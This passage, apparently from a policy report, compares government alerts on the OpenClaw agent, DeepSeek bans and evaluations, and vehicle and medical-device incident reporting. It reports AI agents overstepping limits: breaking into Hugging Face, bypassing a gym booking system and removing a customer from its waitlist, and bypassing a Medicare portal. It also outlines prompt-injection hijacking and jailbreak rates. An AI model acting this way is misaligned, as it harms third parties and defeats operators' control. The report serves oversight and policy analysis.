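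The delays are probably longer than these cases suggest, because a table compiled in 2026 omits incidents discovered later, such as an agent's break-in from June 2026 that a developer discovers in February 2027. The table may also make the developers that search hardest for incidents look worse than those that do not search. OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the seven cases, partly because both reviewed large numbers of past runs and published some of what they found.

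Even the well-documented Hugging Face case has had only limited outside review. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review did not cover the warnings in May and June, or the week when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

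## How a government alert about a named AI tool is issued

An agency that learns of a danger in an AI product, whether from its own tests or from an emailed tip, still has to decide whether to warn people and how forcefully. In the first half of 2026, several governments faced this decision about the same product, OpenClaw, so their choices are easy to compare.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent. People install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model and give it tasks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can then read files, send emails and run other programs without asking at every step. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, uploaded it to GitHub in November 2025 and joined OpenAI the following February, Reuters reported. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), published on 29 January,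 noted that OpenClaw had collected more than 85,000 stars on GitHub, a kind of public bookmark, in about a week. By April its claimed user count was more than three million, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

### What sets off an alert

China's industry ministry issued its first warning about OpenClaw on Thursday 5 February 2026, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which cites Reuters. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks* reported that the ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. The day before the ministry's warning, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national CERT, had published a notice that security researchers had just found more than 230 malicious "skills", the add-ons that give OpenClaw new abilities. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills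 on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) explains that these skills posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools.

Both agencies were reacting to something that had recently become known. CNCERT, China's national CERT, issued its alert on 10 March because far more people were using the program by then, though much of what the alert described was already public. *Agency warns of security risks in AI tool OpenClaw due to vulnerabilities* (Jiang, 2026) reports that CNCERT pointed to surging downloads and to one-click installation on all the major Chinese cloud platforms. Fortune (2026) names Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, JD.com and Baidu among the companies that had adopted OpenClaw or a version of it. One-click installation brings in users who never look at the settings, and CNCERT considered the default settings a serious weakness.

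The number of exposed copies was growing too. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a notice on a Chinese college's website, cites a February count by the company SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 installations that anyone could find from the internet. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reports that by 13 March a centre under China's public-security ministry put the figure above 200,000, with about 23,000 of them in China. Scanners count in different ways, so the real growth may have been smaller than these figures suggest.

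An agency can also issue an alert in response to a news report. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the incident the next day. The harm was trivial, but an agent that bypasses a booking system's limits could do the same on a more important site, as OpenAI's agent had already done with the Medicare portal.

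### What evidence the agency needs

The evidence an agency needs depends on what it wants to claim. To warn that particular versions contain a particular flaw, it can rely on CVE records. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory of 9 March from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, lists six CVE identifiers, a severity score of 9.3 and the affected versions (all those before 2026.1.29). The one vulnerability it describes could let a malicious website take over a developer's agent without the developer doing anything. WASOC had received no reports of attacks on the state government's networks. The advisory gives an administrator nearly all the information they need, but it puts six identifiers beside a single score, so a reader can't tell which of them scored 9.3.

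The agency's staff can check whether a product is unsafe as installed by installing and testing it, and anyone with a spare computer can repeat the check. The public-security ministry's centre reported that OpenClaw's default configuration accepted connections from any outside address and required no login from remote users. It also warned that OpenClaw might store chat records and access keys as plain text.

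CNCERT's alert was broader. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, gives the fullest account of it in English and describes four risks:

- Prompt injections on web pages can trick the agent into leaking passwords or keys.
- The agent can misunderstand its owner and delete emails or other important data.
- Malicious skills can steal keys or give an attacker control of the computer.
- Attackers can exploit vulnerabilities that are already public.

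Neither CGTN nor Jiang mentions a CVE identifier in CNCERT's alert. According to the college notice, at least 110 vulnerabilities had been disclosed by 28 February, three of them with public attack code. Most home users only need to install the latest version, so a list of 110 wouldn't have helped them, but administrators use identifiers to decide which machines to deal with first. For example, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25474 Detail* describes a flaw that lets attackers forge messages from the app Telegram. It affects only people who have switched on a connection mode that is off by default and have not set a secret token for it. Everyone else can give it a low priority, but they couldn't learn that from a general alert.

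Singapore took the most time and relied on longer research. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (AD-2026-005) on 28 May 2026. The advisory is based on a case study by IMDA, another government body, and cites it by page so readers can check the source of each piece of advice. It lists no CVE either.

### Consulting the maker and signing off

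If an alert would reveal a flaw that has no fix, the agency should usually contact the developers first, for the same reasons that researchers accept an embargo. The OpenClaw alerts mostly dealt with published vulnerabilities, known attack methods and default settings that anyone could inspect. Waiting for the developers would therefore have protected few users, though talking to them might have persuaded them to change the defaults.

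An agency can also consult the companies that sell a tool. On 11 March, the industry ministry followed its February warning with detailed guidelines that it developed with AI agent providers and cybersecurity firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. These providers know how their customers install the software, so they can say which advice is practical, but they also profit when people use it. In the guidelines, the ministry told users how to run OpenClaw more safely and did not tell the public to stop using it. This could reflect the providers' influence or the government's own wish to spread AI through the economy.

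The notices from Singapore, Thailand and Western Australia name the agency responsible but not the official who approved them. This matters little for advice. It matters more for an order, because only someone with the legal power to issue it can do so, and its target may challenge it in court. Joint documents take longer to approve because every partner has to agree to the wording. Politicians may also intervene, as the White House did with the US testing centre's assessments.

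### Severity, audience and advice

The table compares eight of the warnings. The second column counts the days since 29 January, when OpenClaw already had its 85,000 stars.

| Issuer and date (2026) | Days | Evidence | CVEs named | Main advice | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's industry ministry, 5 February | 7 | Cases of weak settings | None reported | Take better precautions | Users |
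| Dutch data-protection authority, 12 February | 14 | Doubts about basic security | None reported | Keep it off systems with sensitive data | Users and organisations |
| ThaiCERT, 25 February | 27 | Findings by companies; the Dutch warning | None | Isolate it, limit its permissions, check skills | Users and organisations |
| WASOC, 9 March | 39 | Published vulnerabilities | Six | Install the maker's fixes | Administrators |
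| CNCERT, 10 March | 40 | Growing use; known weaknesses | None reported | Close the management port, isolate it, patch it | Institutions and individuals |
| Public-security ministry's centre, 13 March | 43 | Internet scan; default settings | None reported | Upgrade, keep it on local networks, require a login | Users |
| ThaiCERT, 16 March | 46 | News report of CNCERT's alert | None | Much the same as CNCERT's | Users |
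| Singapore, 28 May | 119 | IMDA case study | None | Limit its access, require human approval for risky actions | Separate lists for individuals and organisations |

Only WASOC gave a severity score. CVSS, a standard scoring system, rates individual flaws, so it can't capture the danger of a program whose default settings, add-ons and own mistakes all add to the risk. The other agencies had to describe the danger in words, which are harder to compare and can change in translation. Jiang quotes CNCERT as calling the default settings "extremely fragile", while The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quotes it as calling them "inherently weak". An administrator who sorts warnings by score couldn't rank CNCERT's.

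Singapore did the most to tailor its advice to different readers. It gives individuals six suggestions, such as keeping passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach. It gives organisations ten, some of which need specialist staff, such as sending the agent's outbound traffic through a filter that can block and record it, and rebuilding the whole environment after a break-in instead of restarting the program.

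*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that CNCERT and an industry association in China followed up on 22 March with guidelines for individuals, businesses, cloud providers and developers. Cloud providers may be the most useful of these audiences. If a provider changes its one-click installation to require a password and block outside connections, it protects every new customer, including those who never read an alert.

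The recommended action should also match the danger. Upgrading OpenClaw removes vulnerabilities that have fixes, but someone who only upgrades still faces the other three risks on CNCERT's list, including malicious skills. The industry ministry's guidelines covered more of the risks. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes their format as "six dos and six don'ts". Users were to run the official latest version, limit its exposure to the internet and grant it as few permissions as possible. They were not to install it from an administrator account, switch off its activity logs or add skills that ask for a password. A person can check most of these in a few minutes.

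A short summary can make good advice confusing. CGTN reports that CNCERT told users to "disable automatic updates" and also to install updates promptly. The first instruction applies to add-ons, because an attacker who takes over a harmless one could send malicious code to everyone who has it. The second applies to OpenClaw itself, and a hurried reader could easily switch off those updates instead.

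### How an alert reaches people, and how it changes on the way

CNCERT and the public-security ministry's centre both posted their alerts on WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use, and state media reported them. US agencies use email lists as well as their websites. When CISA (2026) and its partners published guidance on AI agents in May, CISA emailed a bulletin to its subscribers. Other organisations then pass warnings on to their own people, as CUHK, a university in Hong Kong, did with a statement by the territory's privacy commissioner.

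Many people therefore read an alert second or third hand. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) cites The Hacker News as its source, so CNCERT's warning took six days to get from a Chinese WeChat post to an English-language news site and then to Thailand. The Thai notice leaves out the danger that the agent misunderstands its owner. It adds a method of stealing data through link previews in Telegram and Discord, which neither CGTN nor Jiang mentions in describing CNCERT's alert. It also mentions a reported ban on OpenClaw in Chinese government agencies, although one of Reuters' two sources denied that there was an outright ban at their workplace.

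ThaiCERT relies on material from other organisations because it publishes a lot. The number on the March notice suggests that it was the 148th of the year, or about two a day, and no small team could test that many products. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), published on 25 February, also draws on a security company's blog post, which covered findings by the firm Hudson Rock, advice from Microsoft and the Dutch regulator's warning. Passing on a foreign warning is useful, particularly when few local administrators read the original language. But an official in a third country who treated the CNCERT and ThaiCERT notices as independent findings would be counting the same finding twice. ThaiCERT names its sources, so officials can check for this.

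### Updating and withdrawing an alert

An agency can revise an alert or publish a new one. The Chinese bodies mostly published new ones, with at least five separate documents on OpenClaw between 5 February and 22 March that gave overlapping advice. A user who had saved the first one would not have learned from it that better instructions existed. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice on the gym booking gives the dates it was first published and last changed, so readers can at least see how old the advice is.

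Advice that names a version goes out of date fastest. WASOC's advisory covers versions before 2026.1.29, but the Telegram flaw affects every version up to 2026.1.30 and was fixed in 2026.2.1. A user who checked only WASOC's cut-off could have kept a version that was still vulnerable. A tool's name can also change. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so a hospital searching its computers for "OpenClaw" might miss an early installation. ThaiCERT's notices help by listing the old names.

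Neither Singapore's advisory nor WASOC's gives an expiry date or conditions for withdrawal. This hardly matters for a patched flaw, since the advice becomes irrelevant once everyone has upgraded. But if a warning is about default settings and the developers later fix them, the old warning could put people off the product for a reason that no longer applies, and they would have no easy way of knowing.

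### Five instruments and what they oblige people to do

An alert is one of several ways in which a government can respond to a dangerous AI tool. The table ranks five by force.

| Instrument | Example | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Joint guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Nobody |
| Alert or advisory on a named product | CNCERT and Singapore on OpenClaw, 2026 | Nobody |
| Published evaluation | US testing centre on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Nobody |
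| Restriction on government use | Australia on DeepSeek, February 2025 | Government bodies |
| Order or suspension | Italy on DeepSeek, January 2025 | The company |

The first three have no legal force and are ordered by how hard they are to ignore. A manager can assume that general guidance is meant for someone else, but would find it harder to explain to a board why the company kept using a product after an agency warned about it by name or published test results showing how often it fails. Some advice also has legal consequences for part of its audience. For example, a KEV listing is a warning to everyone but sets deadlines only for US civilian agencies.

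Who issues the alert also matters. The Dutch data-protection authority's warning of 12 February was only advice, but the authority reminded organisations of its powers under EU data-protection law. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, lists those powers as suspending data processing, raiding offices and imposing fines. A Dutch company that ignored the warning and then leaked customer data through OpenClaw would struggle to claim that it could not have known of the risk.

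### Guidance on a whole class of tools

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which covers AI agents in general and names no product or CVE. It divides the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, faults that spread between connected agents and tools, and difficulty finding out who or what caused an action.

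It relies largely on invented cases. In one, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch "and while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the records that would have shown what the insider was doing. Nobody has exploited a vulnerability in the usual sense, so no patch would help. The company should have limited what the agent could delete and who could give it orders.

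The guidance mainly advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access. It lists well over 100 recommended practices, divided among developers, vendors and operators. The other agencies publish the same document as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), so administrators in all five countries get the same advice.

Unlike a product alert, general guidance doesn't go out of date with each release, gives no maker grounds to complain of unfair treatment, and covers tools that no agency has examined. But readers have to work out that it applies to them. Someone who thinks of OpenClaw as a way to clear an inbox may not realise that it is an "agentic AI service". The document opens by stating that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, but then recommends keeping them to low-risk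 tasks. It doesn't say whether an operator with an agent in a critical role should remove it.

General guidance also makes later alerts quicker to write. The Australian Signals Directorate could respond to the gym-booking report in a day partly because the May document already described an agent that uses a loophole to achieve its goal in a way nobody wanted. The August notice summarised the incident, referred to that passage and added a few steps for individuals and for companies that run online services. It did not name the AI assistant, so people using that assistant could not tell from the notice that the warning concerned them in particular.

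### China's limits on OpenClaw in state offices

China also went beyond advice by restricting the use of OpenClaw within its own government. In early March, agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Some notices banned the software, including on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required approval before use. One source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Several workplaces told staff to report existing installations so that officials could check and perhaps remove them. All of this comes from unnamed sources, since the government did not publish the notices.

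Meanwhile, local governments were encouraging people to use and build on OpenClaw. On 7 March, three days before CNCERT's alert, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures offering up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) per project and up to 10 million yuan in seed funding, Caixin (2026) reported. A high-tech zone in Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan on 9 March, and Shanghai promoted OpenClaw through a competition for developers. Thousands of people attended a training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster", named after OpenClaw's mascot, which officials use on a government network with its own cloud security.

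The subsidies and the alerts can be consistent. A bank clerk who installs OpenClaw on an office computer puts customer data at risk, while a start-up testing it on a separate machine mostly risks its own. Longgang also planned service zones that would install OpenClaw for free, and trained installers could choose safer settings than most beginners would. But an ordinary user was unlikely to see these distinctions in the headlines, and the subsidies encouraged people to use OpenClaw while the alerts discouraged them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies "with extraordinary speed" but that people were adopting agents even faster.

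### Orders and bans on DeepSeek

Governments used stronger measures against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

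South Korea reached a similar result with less compulsion. After its privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, but the regulator warned them to be careful about what they typed. New downloads resumed in late April, after the company changed its privacy terms. A suspension that ends when the maker deals with the problems gives it a clearer reason to cooperate than an alert with no end date.

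Australia acted on security grounds instead. On 4 February 2025 the head of its Home Affairs department directed federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. The direction did not affect private citizens. Several other governments, including those of Taiwan and Texas, introduced similar bans around the same time.

Orders like Italy's work only against someone who controls the product. DeepSeek runs its app on its own servers, so it can block a country's users. But it also publishes its models for anyone to download, and neither the company nor a regulator can take those copies back. OpenClaw, like the downloaded models, runs on each owner's machine. A data-protection authority could forbid a particular company to process customer data with it, but could not switch it off for a whole country. For such software, advice may be the strongest measure that reaches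 most users.

### Published evaluations and the charge of trade rivalry

The US testing centre, then called CAISI, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

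| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests obeyed under a jailbreak | 94% (its most secure model) | 8% |
| Likelihood that malicious instructions would hijack an agent | 12 times as high (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Rate of echoing Chinese Communist Party narratives | 4 times as high | Baseline |
| Average cost at similar performance | Baseline (its top model) | 35% lower (one model) |

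The first row is the most useful because it gives actual rates. The hijacking result matters to anyone building an agent that reads emails or web pages, but a ratio alone doesn't show how large the danger is. Twelve times as likely could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, and a company deciding whether to build on R1-0528 would need to know which.

Critics can reasonably suspect that such evaluations serve American industry as much as security. They are part of the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for testing foreign models. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report referred to Chinese models as "adversary AI". According to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), the US commerce secretary called relying on them "dangerous and shortsighted". His department, which exists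 to promote American business, also oversees the testing centre. The summary in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* puts performance, cost and adoption beside security, although a price comparison, which may help buyers, is not a safety warning.

The centre's choice of what to publish supports the same suspicion. It can share its findings on American models privately with the developers, while its full public reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 are both about Chinese models. A reader could conclude that only Chinese models have serious weaknesses, when weaknesses in American models may have been fixed or kept private.

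A government's motives don't make a measurement wrong, and anyone can download these DeepSeek models and repeat the tests. Thousands of companies may run their own copies, and a private warning to DeepSeek would not reach them, so the case for publishing is stronger than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. CAISI's findings are also not always hostile. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models, a modest gap. In July it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model at its release and rated its hacking skills on par with those of an American model only four months older. It also found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other downloadable Chinese models it had tested, although the model's safeguards still allowed it to help develop attacks.

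Rivalry is a poor explanation for China's OpenClaw alerts. China had a possible commercial motive, since the program came from abroad and its creator had joined an American company. But Chinese companies were among its most eager adopters, and agencies in Singapore, the Netherlands and Western Australia also warned about it. Those governments have different interests from China's and reached similar conclusions from separate evidence.

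In DeepSeek's case, the charge is convincing about the language and the choice of what to publish, but much weaker about the security results. The centre could answer most of the charge by publishing the same hijacking and jailbreak tests for American models, with actual rates, and leaving prices for others to report.

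## From incident reports to recalls: automated vehicles and medical devices

China and Singapore issued alerts about OpenClaw, but the alerts did not require anyone to fix it. Regulators of cars and medical devices can make a company fix or withdraw a dangerous product, and they have collected reports of AI failures for years. Some of those reports have led to recalls, though a recall doesn't always solve the problem.

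### What the US road-safety regulator collects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Existing law already let it order any person to file reports, so it did not need a new one. Its older reporting scheme was of little use for these crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the older reports came only quarterly, did not identify cars with automated driving, and covered a crash only if somebody had alleged a defect.

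NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to named companies, including carmakers, robotaxi developers and suppliers such as Nvidia and Bosch. The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

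For either technology, a company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any point in the last 30 seconds before impact and one of these things happened:

- somebody died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag went off

A crash that requires a tow also counts if the car had an automated driving system. Companies report most less serious crashes involving these cars by the 15th of the following month.

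The company does not have to judge whether the software caused the crash. The five days begin when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the account. The AI laws in Europe and California leave a developer much more room to decide that an incident was not serious enough to report, or that its model did not cause it.

Until 2025 companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because its follow-up often started several days later, while companies had to keep staff available at weekends. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash. Together with other cuts, the change reduced the estimated paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. California's agencies, which want AI developers to report within 48 hours, should consider who would read the reports when they arrive.

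Much of what companies file becomes public. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* offers monthly data files that name the company and model and describe each crash. A company can ask to withhold only three fields, which are probably the ones an outside investigator would most want to read: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

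### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the vehicle tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging the next morning. Cruise left it out of the report it filed with NHTSA that day and out of the follow-up report ten days after the crash. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In early November, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

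Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accept extra reporting duties. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. The two penalties totaled $2 million, a small sum for General Motors, and losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more.

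Officials could catch the omission because the crash was on video and an injured woman was in hospital. If an AI agent does something wrong on a server, the developer's log may be the only full record. A penalty for false reports deters a company much less when the company controls all the evidence.

### A Waymo crash and the recall that followed

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, filed a recall in November 2026 that began with a single crash. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a robotaxi stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing cars then hid the officer from its sensors, the way looked clear, and the robotaxi moved forward and hit another vehicle.

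The reporting deadlines below follow from the Standing General Order, assuming Waymo learned of the crash the day it happened. The last two dates come from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

| Date in 2026 | Days since crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 0 | The collision |
| 13 May, or 15 June for a less serious crash | 5 or 38 | Waymo's report to NHTSA falls due |
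| Mid-September | About 130 | Waymo starts sending out new software |
| 6 November | 182 | Waymo completes the update |
| 19 November | 195 | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo had finished the repair before it filed the recall. A recall under US car law is a legal procedure and doesn't require the cars to be taken anywhere. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, notify owners and fix the fault free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, meaning it acted before anyone ordered it to. AutoSpies attributes part of the paperwork delay to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about hand signals. It is unclear whether Waymo's crash report started those talks.

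Reaching the owners was easy. Waymo's earlier filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), states that the company owned all the cars that might be affected. An ordinary carmaker has to write to thousands of drivers, some of whom ignore the letter.

### Recalls that did not end the problem

Even a fix that reaches every car may not work. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus in 2025 set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November that year and filed the recall in December. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the known incidents came after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis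 are still running school bus stop signs*.

The update clearly did not eliminate the fault, but it may still have helped. Almost a year had passed, Waymo's fleet had probably grown, and more people were watching for the fault.

Construction zones caused similar trouble. The Washington Times (2026) lists one robotaxi that drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone near Phoenix on 11 April, five such cases on 19 April, and seven robotaxis that drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, and freeway trips resumed over the summer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

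California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways within days, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide the following week and then filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars. It has no software fix for this fault yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo said the autumn incidents involved no collisions, so the Standing General Order did not require it to report them. The state's action on permits also took effect sooner than the federal recall. A regulator that can suspend a product can act before the maker has found a fix.

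### The letter of 8 July 2026

NHTSA also issues warnings without a recall. On 8 July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to companies developing driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called the failure a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are edge cases.

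The agency published the letter but did not name any company or incident, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A fire chief could not have learned from it which company's cars to watch for. Local media had reported one example from Dallas in late May, when a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

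The Standing General Order covers crashes, so NHTSA could not rely on it to learn of cars that blocked an ambulance without touching it. Anyone can report a safety problem through the agency's website or hotline, and the order notes that the agency also considers incidents without a crash. Morrison did not say where his cases came from.

The letter set no deadline for a fix, but Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of the month and reminded them of NHTSA's enforcement powers. The letter was stronger than most of the alerts about OpenClaw because its recipients could change the product themselves and knew that NHTSA could force a recall. Waymo began its hand-signal update about ten weeks later, but the crash that prompted the update happened before the letter, so the letter may not have been the reason.

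California has since passed a law to collect the missing reports. The law, signed on 30 September, will require companies to keep records of obstructions, immobilised cars and requests from emergency officials, and send them to the DMV every quarter, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The DMV will publish totals for each manufacturer. Most of the law doesn't take effect until July 2028. Firefighters already have a faster channel, a dedicated emergency line that companies have had to answer within 30 seconds since July 2026.

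### Why the crash counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA warns against using its public data files to conclude that the company with the fewest crashes is the safest, because companies do not have to tell it how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. Totals from the AI incident databases have the same weakness. In NHTSA's data, one crash can also appear in several reports.

Dividing by distance would help, but it would not solve the problem for driver-assistance systems. Some cars send data to their maker immediately after a crash. Makers of other cars may hear nothing unless the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. Take two invented carmakers:

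| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 40 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting rules | 50 | 40 |
| Crashes the maker learns about and reports | 48 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per 10 million miles | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Actual crashes per 10 million miles | 5 | 10 |

Maker B has twice the crash rate of Maker A, but it looks about twice as safe when measured by reported crashes per mile. It also has little reason to install better crash recording, which would make its reported rate look worse.

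Robotaxi operators monitor their cars closely, so comparisons between operators are fairer if they publish mileage. Even then, a company that drives only on quiet streets in dry weather should have fewer crashes than one that drives on icy freeways. The reports are much better suited to NHTSA's main purpose of spotting crashes that need investigating.

### How a faulty medical device reaches the FDA

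The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that contain AI. A maker must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

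Unlike most AI laws, the rule on malfunctions covers some near misses. If the hospital discharge tool counted as a medical device in the United States, its maker might have to report the wrong dose that the pharmacist caught. But a tool that only drafts letters might well fall outside the definition. The maker would also have to report the error only if it knew about it, and no rule requires the pharmacist or her hospital to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

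Boris Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on a little over 800 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. The great majority concerned just two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so most of the devices had no reports. A device without reports could be safe, rarely used, or failing in ways that nobody notices.

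Reports also often left fields blank or contained too little detail. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices with AI. They judged that 108 might involve the AI, and they could not tell for another 148, about a third of the total.

Failures often begin outside the algorithm. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) found that problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82 per cent of the 266 medical device events it examined. Mistakes by the people using the devices accounted for 7 per cent of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. A report that described only the software would miss both kinds of problem.

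Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE's form has no good place to report drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as patients or equipment change. If a hospital sees 200 cancers a year and its scan reader goes from missing 5 per cent of them to missing 8 per cent, the misses rise from 10 to 16. Each miss looks like an error the device always made, so no doctor can say which six are due to drift. A report on a single patient can't show this increase, so the FDA would need regular accuracy figures from the places that use the device.

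*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. These figures do not show how many recalls began with a MAUDE report, since makers can also find faults in their own tests. Makers usually start recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

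### What general-purpose AI lacks

Car and medical device regulators can get a reported fault fixed because they know which product has it, have the legal power to demand a correction, and can rely on the maker to reach the owners. With general-purpose AI, the faulty product is harder to identify and the legal power to demand a correction is weaker. A crash report identifies a particular car, but a chatbot's user often can't tell which model or version gave an answer.

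The EU's AI Office has legal power to recall the most capable models, but no US federal agency has a comparable power over general-purpose models, and California's emergency orders are still a proposal. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a defect. Under US car law, the test is whether a fault poses an unreasonable risk to safety. That is hard to judge for a robotaxi, and harder for a general-purpose model because its uses range from writing poems and discharge letters to attacking servers.

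Reaching owners may be the easiest part when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it for everyone at once, much as Waymo updates its fleet. The developer can also notify its direct customers, but it may not know which hospitals use a tool that one of those customers built. When a model can be downloaded, as DeepSeek's can, nobody can recall the copies people already have, and there may be no list of users to notify.

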